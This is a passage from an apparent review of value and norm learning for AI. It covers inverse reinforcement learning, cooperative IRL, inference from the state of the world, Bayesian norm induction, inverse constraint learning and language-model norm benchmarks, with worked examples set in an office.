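The methods described so far assume that the demonstrator is roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense, biases and lapses. The machine observes only the resulting behaviour, the policy p(R). With a suitable planner, any reward function can produce any policy, so the observations don't restrict R at all without assumptions about the planner.

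Scientists often settle such cases by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they show that this doesn't help. Here are some explanations of an employee who always waits:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The client to hear one voice | Sensibly, with some human biases |
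| Nothing | She waits whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly what she does | She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The client to hear conflicting answers | Like the sensible employee, but with every preference reversed |

A program for the second, third or fourth explanation needs little more than a description of her behaviour. Every explanation has to reproduce that behaviour, so these three are about as short as any explanation can be. The last explanation is the first with two minus signs added, one to the reward and one to the planner, so it is hardly longer. Preferring simpler explanations therefore doesn't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

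The proof depends on a "reasonable" programming language, because a contrived language could make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. They support this by noting how much detail a full account of human bias would need, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even without the conjecture, simplicity can't single out the person's real values, because putting a minus sign on both the values and the planning gives an explanation that fits the same behaviour and is about as simple. More data wouldn't help, because the argument assumes the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation.

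### Narrowing the candidates

People nevertheless routinely infer what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. They call these normative assumptions and conclude that machines need some too. The noisy-choice formula is one such assumption, since it rules out the employee who reliably does the opposite of what she wants. Their theorem is therefore an objection to learning values from only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations, which working systems do not do.

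These assumptions can be wrong. The formula treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. If an employee forgets the attachment in every second message, a machine that uses the formula will infer that she hardly cares whether the client gets it. Skalse and Abate note that most IRL also assumes that people are neutral about risk and discount the future at a constant rate, though psychologists have found that both assumptions are often false. Chan and colleagues (2021), whose work they review, found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves. This is moderately encouraging, because no model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right.

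Watching people in varied settings also helps. Cao and colleagues (2021), whose result Skalse and Abate describe, showed that combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity for one common model of noisy choice. At the firm, a week when the account manager is away and a week when a client threatens to leave would rule out many explanations that fit an ordinary month. But varied settings can't separate β from d unless the machine also has information, from a source other than the employee's behaviour, about what is at stake in at least one of them. If it were given the fact that one option in some other choice was worth exactly 1 more to her, and she took that option 73% of the time, it could calculate that β is 1 and that waiting is worth 2.

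Machines can also learn from evidence other than demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows how to treat many kinds of evidence, including rewards, punishments and even the condition of a room, as noisy choices from a set of options. A learner can then interpret all of this evidence with the same kind of formula and combine the results, but it still has to specify the options correctly. For example, a colleague who says nothing about an early message may have chosen silence over a rebuke, or may not have noticed the message.

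### People who mean to teach

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the demonstrator is doing a task for her own purposes, not trying to teach. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify two flaws in this approach. First, a robot that adopted the reward function of a person who wants coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for her. Second, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot how to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would show it where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

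In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches and acts. Because the robot's ignorance lowers the reward for both, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though no one programs in teaching or learning as a separate goal.

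One of their examples shows how far teaching can depart from ordinary expert behaviour. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this kind of behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00 on her turn, which is 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more.

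The same arithmetic gives the range of θ in which teaching is worthwhile. Making two staples, followed by 90 more, is worth 92(1 − θ), and the mixed option is worth 51, so she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned to navigate a grid from demonstrations, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstration also visited other good spots, and the robot did better afterwards. Teaching worked best when the robot modelled the human as fairly but not perfectly reliable (a middling β). If the robot assumes the human acts randomly, it learns nothing from the demonstration,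 and if it assumes perfection, too many reward functions predict the same path for it to tell them apart.

These simulated humans followed a strategy that an algorithm had computed for them, and real people and robots can't agree on one in advance. The algorithm also required a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and dropped the requirement that the human be fully rational. The simulated humans still taught the robots, which still benefited from the teaching.

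Real people do change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of a cook who washes her hands with great care after touching raw chicken, so that an onlooker can't miss it. In their model, someone who is merely doing a task follows the noisy-choice formula. Someone who is showing it picks a course of action in proportion to

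P(observer infers the right reward function, given that course of action)^α,

where a larger α means that the teacher concentrates more on the most informative options. The teacher thus reasons about an observer who is reasoning about her.

Ho and colleagues tested this on about 60 people, who moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The others earned one if a partner, who would see their path, could work out where the goal was. On trials where the model predicted that the two groups would differ, those showing a partner the goal took the more revealing route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those just trying to reach it.

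A second experiment, with about 60 more people, used a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some that deducted points. People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing how to do it wandered over several safe colours and even went in loops. They returned to a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing the task. A standard IRL algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the paths of people showing the task, even though it assumes that the demonstrator is only doing it.

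A learner that knows it is being taught could in principle learn more from the actions it observes. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a literal observer, who takes each action as a means to a practical goal, from a pragmatic one, who also asks what the demonstrator wants to convey. The paper uses this distinction to help explain why children copy some actions and not others. If an adult deliberately taps a box before opening it, a pragmatic observer has reason to think the tapping matters. The same reasoning misleads an observer who mistakes ordinary behaviour for a lesson, and most behaviour at the firm is not meant to teach. If the supervisor wanted the newcomer to learn the rule, he might pause over an unsent reply and point to the account manager's name, but her colleagues wait without trying to show her anything.

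He could also just tell her. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compares teaching by demonstration with teaching by language in a game where teacher and learner don't always perceive the same things. It found that mismatched perception harmed teaching by language more, but that demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. Demonstration is therefore a poor way to teach a rule with exceptions, since showing someone waiting doesn't convey "unless she is ill".

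### What people leave behind

People shape the places they live and work in, so the condition of a place is evidence of what they want. If the newcomer came in on a Sunday and found a tray of old draft replies, all initialled by the account manager, she could guess part of the rule without having seen anybody follow it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

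Their algorithm takes one snapshot and considers the possible histories that could have led to it. For each candidate reward function, it computes

P(snapshot | reward) = sum of P(history | reward) over all histories that end in the snapshot,

using a version of the noisy-choice model for the probability of each history. It then looks for the reward function that makes the snapshot most likely.

In a made-up example, a vase stands near a path in a woman's house, and she has walked past it 20 times. If she didn't care about it, she would have a 10% chance of breaking it on each pass, so it would survive all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If she cares about it and always steps around it, it is certain to survive. A robot that began with even odds and found the vase intact would be about 89% sure that she cares.

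Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms. A robot rewarded only for reaching a door also learned to avoid a vase and a toy train on the way. A rival method that penalised every change to the room immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. In another room, a robot with no assigned task saw apples in a basket and picked more. When a battery was missing and the train was running, the robot inferred both that the owner wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries, because the snapshot was consistent with either. It still acted correctly by putting in a new battery.

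The method failed with a vase in a far corner. The owner had never had a reason to walk there, so the vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, and the robot broke it. This seriously limits the method's use for learning norms, because many norms concern things that hardly anybody has had occasion to do. Shah and colleagues did find that the robot takes the vase into account if it doesn't know where the owner started, because it then considers histories in which she walked through the corner.

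The algorithm also relied on a complete description of how the rooms work and on features that the researchers had chosen. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-chosen features with learned ones and trained a model to infer which actions probably led to a given state. Simulated robots could then reproduce a particular movement skill from a single state. This is a considerable technical advance, but it is harder to infer an office's rules from its tidiness than to infer what a moving robot is doing from its posture.

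### Onions and cultural values

The methods so far infer what one person wants. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington applied IRL to groups. The university presented the result as a sign that AI could learn cultural values by observing human behaviour (University of Washington, 2025). The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos in the United States as more collectivist on average, so Oliveira and colleagues expected the Latino participants to help more.

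Participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs in adjoining kitchens each made onion soup and earned 10 points for every soup they delivered within 60 seconds. The chef on the right had to walk much further for onions. The chef on the left could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this left less time for their own soups. Participants played on the left in Rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in Round 2. Their partner was a computer program, though they didn't know this. The program called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. All participants received the same kind of payment, however many soups they made.

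In Round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants 0.14. The difference was statistically significant in that round only. Sharing varied much more within each group than between them, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, so by a rough calculation group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation between players. In Round 2, the program helped a randomly chosen half of the participants. Those it helped shared significantly more in Round 3 than in Round 1, and the others shared about as much as before.

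Oliveira and colleagues then took 2,958 stretches of play from Round 1, each beginning when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in a pot or on the bridge. The player gave the onion away in 476 of them. The researchers described each moment of the game by 18 numbers, such as the chef's distance from the stove and whether the other chef had an onion. A small neural network turned these numbers into a reward, and a second algorithm learned to earn that reward. Training adjusted the network until the algorithm visited the same situations about as often as the human players had. The researchers did this separately for each group. For comparison, they trained one agent only on sharing and another only on cooking.

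The learned rewards matched the players' behaviour. Both groups' reward functions gave a high value to onions in the pot. If that value is set to 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward function learned from Latino players and 0.08 in the one learned from White players. When the researchers applied these reward functions to six new kitchen layouts without further training, the one learned from Latino players favoured sharing more in every layout.

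The last test used money instead of onions. At each of 100 steps, an agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a second agent with a much smaller salary. Both had random expenses. Oliveira and colleagues reused the two learned numbers in the first agent's reward. It earned 1 for having money and either 0.27 or 0.08 when the other agent had some, and it was penalised if it ran out. The agent with the Latino players' number donated more often. With either number, the agent tended to give more when it was well off and the other had little.

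The experiment shows that IRL can turn an average difference in behaviour into a few readable numbers, and that a machine can act on them in a kitchen it hasn't seen. A claim about "cultural values" is much broader than this evidence, which covers one behaviour in one game and two groups in one country. In Round 1, men shared more than women, and this difference was about twice as large as the one between the groups. Men made up 48% of the Latino participants but only 22% of the White ones. Oliveira and colleagues confirmed that Latino participants were significantly more helpful as a group, but the reward functions were learned from each group's play without adjusting for gender, so some of the gap between 0.27 and 0.08 may reflect gender.

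Noise could also explain some of the difference between the groups. Under the noisy-choice formula, a player for whom sharing is worth 2 less than cooking shares 12% of the time if β is 1 and 18% if β is 0.75. A group that plays a little less precisely will therefore share more, even if it cares no more about the other chef. The measure also divides onions given away by soups made, so a slow cook who gives away one onion scores higher than a fast cook who does the same. Participants who had just received help also became more generous, which looks like reciprocity. A reward function learned from Round 1 alone can't capture that, because nobody had received help yet.

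The donation task is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. The researchers chose the features in the first game by hand, and also decided that "onions in pot" corresponds to "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource". Once they had carried the numbers over, an agent that gained more from the other agent having money could be expected to donate more. The test shows that the planner works, but not whether Latino participants would also donate more than White ones, because no people played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues raise this issue themselves, and cite a study of Maasai men in East Africa who played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it as a local gift-giving tradition. If describing the same game differently can change what people do, numbers learned in the onion game may not apply to money.

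### Learning what a value means

Values are hard to infer from choices partly because a choice reflects both what somebody thinks a value such as fairness requires and how much weight she gives it. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn the two separately. They replace the single reward with a list of rewards, one for each value. The "grounding" of the values is how an action scores on each one, and an agent's value system is the set of weights it uses to add up the scores. At the firm, two employees might agree that an early reply is prompt but risks contradicting the account manager, and still disagree about whether to send it because one gives promptness more weight.

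To learn both parts, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues combine IRL with preference-based learning, which uses comparisons between two courses of action instead of demonstrations. Comparisons can separate information that demonstrations combine. For example, an employee who says which of two replies is more prompt reveals what she means by promptness, whether or not she would send either.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluated the method on two simulated problems, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. In the first, the hard part is learning what the values mean. In the second, the weights are hard to learn because the values are correlated. If the quick route is usually also the cheap one, a driver's choice of it doesn't show which she cares about. The method also needs a list of relevant values to start from, so it could learn what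 "promptness" means at the firm only if somebody had already put promptness on the list.

People can check explicit rewards. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes learning the reward function from expert data separately from any particular agent, so that people can inspect it, correct it and reuse it with another system. The paper sets out a research programme with a toy illustration, but such a reward function would be useful in an office. If a supervisor saw that the system had given early replies a positive reward because the account manager sends so many of them, they could correct the mistake before the system wrote to a client. They would need to know what the staff expect of each other, which a reward function fitted to each person's choices doesn't represent.

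## Inferring shared norms from what a group does

Methods that infer what each employee wants can miss the firm's rule about the account manager. To learn it, a machine has to look for a rule that all the employees follow, even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

Norm inference means estimating which rules a group shares from what its members do, avoid and punish. The main evidence is behaviour that people's own desires don't explain. An employee who never writes to clients early may just be slow. But if twelve employees with different jobs and temperaments never do, even though several of them could earn a client's thanks that way, a shared rule is the more plausible explanation.

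### A worked example

Suppose the machine gives the firm's rule a probability of 0.1 at first. It expects an employee to wait for the account manager 95% of the time if the rule exists and 50% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each case of waiting multiplies the odds on the rule by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after five independent cases they are

(1/9) × 1.9⁵ ≈ 2.75,

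which is a probability of about 0.73. Five more cases would bring it to about 0.99.

The 50% is how often employees would wait if they followed only their own wishes, and the result depends heavily on it. If the client is furious and a quick answer would earn a bonus, an employee without a rule might wait only 10% of the time. A single case of waiting then raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.51. But if employees would wait 95% of the time with or without a rule, a thousand cases of waiting would leave the probability at 0.1. A norm learner therefore needs a model of individual desires first, and any error in that model carries over to the norms it infers. The cases also have to be independent. If all five employees sat in the same meeting until the account manager answered, they count as only one case.

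A different rule may fit the same cases. Suppose all five questions arrived in the morning and the account manager answered each of them at noon. The employees would have behaved the same way if the rule were that nobody writes to clients before noon. If each rule starts with a probability of 0.1, and the probability that there is no rule starts at 0.8, then each rule has a probability of 0.43 after the five cases. More mornings like these will never make one rule more probable than the other.

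A morning when the account manager answers at ten would help distinguish the two rules. If a colleague then writes to the client at half past ten, she breaks the noon rule but not the account-manager rule. The probability of the noon rule drops from 0.43 to 0.07, and that of the account-manager rule rises to 0.70. Seeing a colleague still waiting at two in the afternoon when the account manager hasn't answered would also help, but it raises the probability of the account-manager rule only to 0.59. The rise is smaller because people often wait for reasons of their own, whereas they seldom do what a rule they accept forbids.

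### Norms as formal rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built this kind of reasoning into simulated agents. They extended Markov games, a standard model in which several agents act step by step in a shared world, each with its own reward function. In their norm-augmented Markov games, each agent also assumes that everyone follows the same rules and has beliefs about what those rules are.

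The shared world is an orchard beside a river, where agents earn reward by eating apples. Apples grow back faster where more are left, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so some agent has to clean it. Each agent has a territory and one of three roles, and the others can recognise its role by its appearance.

A norm in this model is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 1 if the agent has violated the norm and 0 if it hasn't. A prohibition specifies some actions and a result they must not have. For example, an agent must not move to a square that has apples on it and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent who is a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The firm's rule would be a prohibition on writing to a client whom the account manager hasn't answered. A rule that every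 client gets an answer by the end of the day would be an obligation.

Agents care about their own reward and about the norms they believe in. The adjusted reward for an action is

own reward − sum over norms of (probability of the norm × cost of violating it),

where the sum covers only the norms that the action would violate. Suppose an early message is worth 0.5 to the newcomer, and breaking the rule would cost her 1. If she gives the rule a probability of 0.73, writing is worth 0.5 − 0.73 = −0.23, and she waits. At 0.43 it is worth 0.07, and she writes.

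The agents in the experiments used shortcuts instead of this sum. Some obeyed a norm only once its probability reached 0.95, so they would have ignored the firm's rule at 0.73. Others drew a random set of norms, weighted by their probabilities, and obeyed it for 10 or 15 steps before drawing again. When an obligation came due, an agent stopped collecting apples and planned how to fulfil it.

To learn the norms, an agent works out how the others would act if they knew a given norm for certain. It then uses a noisy-choice formula like the one in IRL to calculate how probable their actual behaviour was under that norm. Exact updating would require calculating a probability for every combination of norms, and 68 candidate norms have 2⁶⁸ combinations, or about 300 billion billion. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead updated each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force, which takes 68 small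 calculations.

### Too many norms

In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five of the 68 candidate norms (two prohibitions and three obligations). A newcomer initially gave each candidate a probability of 0.05, then lived among the agents for 300 steps. It learned most of the five norms in those 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error needed millions. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because its newcomer started with a list of candidates that included the five norms and a reasonably accurate model of how the orchard works.

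The newcomer also came to believe in many norms that nobody followed. Recall is the share of the real norms that it learned, and precision is the share of its believed norms that were real. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan counted a norm as learned at a probability of 0.95 and averaged over 13 runs:

| Steps | Recall, five real norms | Precision, five real norms | Recall, one real norm | Precision, one real norm |
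|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.06 |

By a rough calculation from these averages, a newcomer among agents with five norms ended up believing in about 13 norms, four of them real. Among agents with only one norm, it still believed in nine or ten. More experience lowered precision because the newcomer kept adding false norms along with true ones.

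Some of the false norms came from regularities in the orchard. Newcomers often concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The cleaners never let it get that dirty, so nobody ever broke this supposed rule. Similarly, a machine at the firm might infer that writing to clients on Sundays is forbidden, when nobody does it because the office is closed.

Other false norms overlapped with real ones. A river that is more than 40% dirty is also more than 30% dirty, so behaviour that supports a rule about one threshold tends to support a rule about the other. A learner that considered the rules jointly would have little reason to believe one once the other explained the behaviour. Statisticians call this explaining away, and it can't happen when the learner updates each rule separately. At the firm, after ten mornings on which everyone waited until noon, separate updating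 gives both the account-manager rule and the noon rule a probability of 0.99, and the machine obeys both. If it treats them as competing explanations, each gets about 0.50, and the machine has good reason to look for a morning on which the two rules predict different behaviour.

### Duties that are hard to fulfil

One of the real obligations required the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this obligation an average probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner, who was usually moving, to pay, and the payment often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence that the obligation did not exist.

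Suppose the firm expects employees to speak to every new client by phone on the first day, but clients rarely pick up. A machine assigns employees a 95% chance of success if the duty exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each day without a conversation then divides its odds that the duty exists by 18. If it used the correct success rate for dutiful employees, 20%, the same day would lower the odds by only 11%. It would do better still if it counted unanswered calls, because repeated attempts suggest a duty to call. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that better learners should distinguish an unintended failure from the absence of a norm.

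### From one generation to the next

In another experiment, six agents, two in each role, had limited lifespans. When one died, a "child" replaced it, with the same role and almost no belief in any norm. Three experienced agents supplied the norms at the start. The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Although 300 steps had been enough to learn most obligations in the main experiment, obligations did not reliably survive here even when agents lived for 600 steps, and the whole group eventually forgot them.

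One cause was that children saw too few examples of duties. Everybody keeps a prohibition, so a child could learn it from five others, but it could learn the duties of its role only from its "parent". The random drawing of norms probably made this worse. Agents drew a new set every ten steps, and an agent abandoned an unfinished duty if the new set left it out. Suppose a duty takes 30 steps and an agent is 80% sure of it. The duty has to be in three draws in a row, so the agent finishes it only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Its child then sees the duty fulfilled less often, becomes less sure of it and fulfils it less often. A firm with high turnover could lose a duty in a similar way if only one employee at a time performs it.

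Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also put three learners together with no experienced agents and no norms to learn. The learners tried out rules they thought might exist, took each other's behaviour as evidence and gradually agreed on a shared set, without any punishment. Many of these were arbitrary norms, rules whose content brings no direct benefit, such as not moving while facing east. A norm that learners wrongly believe exists can therefore become real once they all adopt it. If a firm installed several such machines and they learned mainly from one another, they might end up following rules that no employee had ever followed.

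### Inferring what experts avoid

Related methods, known as inverse constraint learning or inverse constrained reinforcement learning, look only for prohibitions. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains the approach by analogy with IRL, except that the machine looks for constraints the expert implicitly satisfies instead of a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019) developed a version in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later built on.

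In this version, the machine already knows the reward, for example that people prefer short routes. It predicts how they would behave if only the reward mattered, and compares this with what they do. For a path that the constraints allow, the noisy-choice formula, with β set to 1, becomes

P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the allowed paths. A forbidden path has probability zero. Forbidding a path that nobody took makes Z smaller, which makes the paths that people did take more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most expected behaviour without ruling out anything the machine has seen.

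Suppose there are three routes from the newcomer's desk to the meeting room. Based on distance alone, the machine predicts that people will cut through the director's office 60% of the time, take the corridor 37% of the time and go round by the garden 3% of the time. It then observes ten colleagues all take the corridor. If the director's office is off limits, the probability that each person takes the corridor rises from 0.37 to 0.37/0.40, or 0.925, and the ten observations together become about 9,500 times as likely. If the garden is off limits too, that likelihood roughly doubles.

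By this measure, the best explanation is always that everything nobody did is forbidden. To avoid this conclusion, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, starting with the one that rules out the most expected behaviour, and stop when the next one would improve the fit too little. They measure the improvement with a logarithm, so that it doesn't grow with the number of observations. Forbidding the director's office scores 0.92, and forbidding the garden as well adds another 0.08. With a threshold of 0.1, which worked well in their simulations, the machine would forbid the director's office and leave the garden open. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between the probability of the demonstrations and the size of the set of constraints.

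Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first used inverse reinforcement learning to learn how people cross the same space when it is empty. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three squares of free floor as forbidden. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely have made that move anyway.

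The method has two further weaknesses as a way of learning norms. It can't distinguish a rule from a physical barrier such as a wall, even though people can break a rule in an emergency. It also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint, so a single early message from a colleague would prevent the machine from learning the firm's rule. The Bayesian learner could still infer the rule, because a violation only lowers a norm's probability.

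Watching experts do several tasks should reduce the number of false constraints, because the experts then have reasons to go to more places. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a method that can infer one constraint from several tasks. A simulated learner looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows. The method then revises the constraint to best separate the situations the learner enters from those the experts enter. If the learner cuts through the director's office on every errand and the experts never do, the method marks the office as forbidden.

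Experts may also want different things. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated one expert who liked walking on grass and another who liked rocks, while water was forbidden to both. Their algorithm received 20 paths that were not labelled by expert. It sorted the paths into two groups, fitted a separate reward function to each and searched for constraints that made the behaviour of both more likely. At the firm, it might find that some employees value speed and others thoroughness, but all wait for the account manager.

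Over 50 runs in a small grid, the method had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.96. These figures are much better than those from the orchard, but a forbidden square is much easier to learn than a duty with a deadline. Separating the two kinds of expert made little difference to the constraints, since the algorithm still reached a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.94 when it treated all the paths as the work of one kind. The method still sometimes forbids harmless squares that neither expert had a reason to visit. It must be told in advance how many kinds of expert there are, and it can't represent rules that people usually keep but sometimes break, such as most office rules.

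### Adding language models

All these methods search a space of possible rules that somebody has defined in advance. That is feasible for an orchard or a grid, but nobody could list every rule an office might have. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest several ways language models could help. Norms could be written as ordinary sentences, and a language model could judge whether an action complies with them. The model could also translate written rules into formal ones and supply the starting probabilities, using what it has learned from text about which rules are common.

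Better starting probabilities would remove many false norms. In the orchard, a ban on moving while facing east started at a probability of 0.05, like every other candidate norm. Evidence as strong as ten cases of waiting at the firm would raise that to 0.97. If a language model had rated the rule absurd and started it at 0.001, the same evidence would raise it only to 0.38. But groups do have absurd rules, and a machine with these starting probabilities would be slow to learn them.

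In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) treat norm inference as part of a larger programme to jointly align AI systems and institutions with what people value. They warn that agents that don't recognise norms could erode the informal understandings people rely on when those agents work as moderators or remote employees. They recommend norm-augmented Markov games as a way for agents to recognise norms as "collective behavior unexplained by individual desires". Zhi-Xuan helped develop those games, so the recommendation is not an independent endorsement.

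Edelman and colleagues argue that an agent must also be able to reason about what a norm is for. In one of their examples, an AI moderator enforces a ban on slurs so rigidly that it excludes members of a minority who have reclaimed one. They suggest that an agent could consider which rules the people affected would agree to and what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They also argue that a norm written as plain text has too little structure for an AI system to reason about it reliably. They leave open how to turn written norms into a structured form, and the paper reports no experiment on norm inference that would test the proposal.

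*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can infer norms by themselves. It placed a newcomer in simulated cafés, shops and other places where everyone was subject to one of 50 hidden, arbitrary norms, such as queueing in a zigzag. The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the norm, and a visible mark appeared on anyone who broke it. It then had to finish a task in a new episode without a single violation. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44.0% of the time, and 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm. The best human attempts reached 88%, but this figure counts only the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it is a poor guide to how an average person would do.

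The models' beliefs hardly improved when they watched others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. It kept this belief after seeing others make 173 such moves without penalty, until it was itself penalised for a different reason. Any one of those moves should have refuted the rule, because violations in this world always bring a visible penalty. The models had the opposite problem from the newcomer in the orchard, which drew too many conclusions from compliance. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on related tasks, its success on new norms rose from zero to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

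When language models do learn from what others do, they may copy too much of it. *Reading the Room* gave some agents in its debates personal quirks that nobody enforced, and newcomers tended to copy these along with the real norm. One wrote down a rule that required the group's actual marker and three irrelevant quirks, all in the same sentence. The researchers then limited answers to 200 words and introduced quirks that took up a lot of space, such as starting with a sonnet. The newcomers kept copying the quirks and got worse at both the task and following the norm. With the strongest model, performance on both fell by more than half.

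These failures are a reason to divide the work as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest. A language model could propose rules that nobody had thought to list, and an explicit Bayesian calculation could track the evidence. Such a calculation would have dropped the six-square rule after the first unpunished move. It would also have to evaluate the candidate rules jointly, or the language model's longer list would only lead it to accept more false norms.

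## Learning from disapproval and other social reactions

A machine can learn a rule much faster from how people react to a breach than from watching them keep it. With the made-up numbers from the newcomer example, seeing one early message annoy someone gives her as much evidence as 21 more days of watching her colleagues wait. Reactions also show how far a rule extends. If nobody minds when she tells a client "we got your message", the rule probably covers answers but not acknowledgements.

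### What a frown leaves open

A frown shows that something was wrong, but rarely what it was. Suppose the newcomer writes to a client before the account manager has answered, uses the client's first name, attaches a file and doesn't copy in the supervisor. Later the account manager frowns at her. Before the frown, she thought each of these four actions had a 20% chance of being the only one that broke a rule, and that there was a 20% chance that none did. She expects a frown 60% of the time if she has broken a rule and 10% of the time if she hasn't, since people are sometimes in a bad mood. After the frown, she can be 96% sure that she broke some rule, but the probability for each action has only risen from 20% to 24%.

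She can narrow down the cause of the frown by changing what she does. Suppose her next message keeps the early timing and the first name but drops the attachment and adds the supervisor. A second frown would raise the probability to 42% each for the timing and the first name. If nobody frowned, the timing and the first name would fall to 15% each, and the other two would rise to 33% each. The absence of a frown is weaker evidence because people often don't react to a breach.

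In practice, she may do twenty other things between the message and the frown. She then has to work out which of her earlier actions caused it, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. People also seldom explain their disapproval. *Reading the Room* points out that they typically enforce norms through silence, avoidance or exclusion, and that online communities often remove a post without giving a reason.

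### Normative competence

Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell define normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust one's conduct. Li and colleagues built their NormGym test around this idea. The definition doesn't require knowing any particular norm, so a newcomer who knows nothing about a firm may still be highly competent. A language model may be able to recite office etiquette without having this ability.

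The definition also has an exact version. Take a range of groups with different rules and sanctions, and let an agent act in them without knowing the rules. It is ε-competent if, averaged over these groups,

reward of an agent that knows the rules − reward of the learner ≤ ε.

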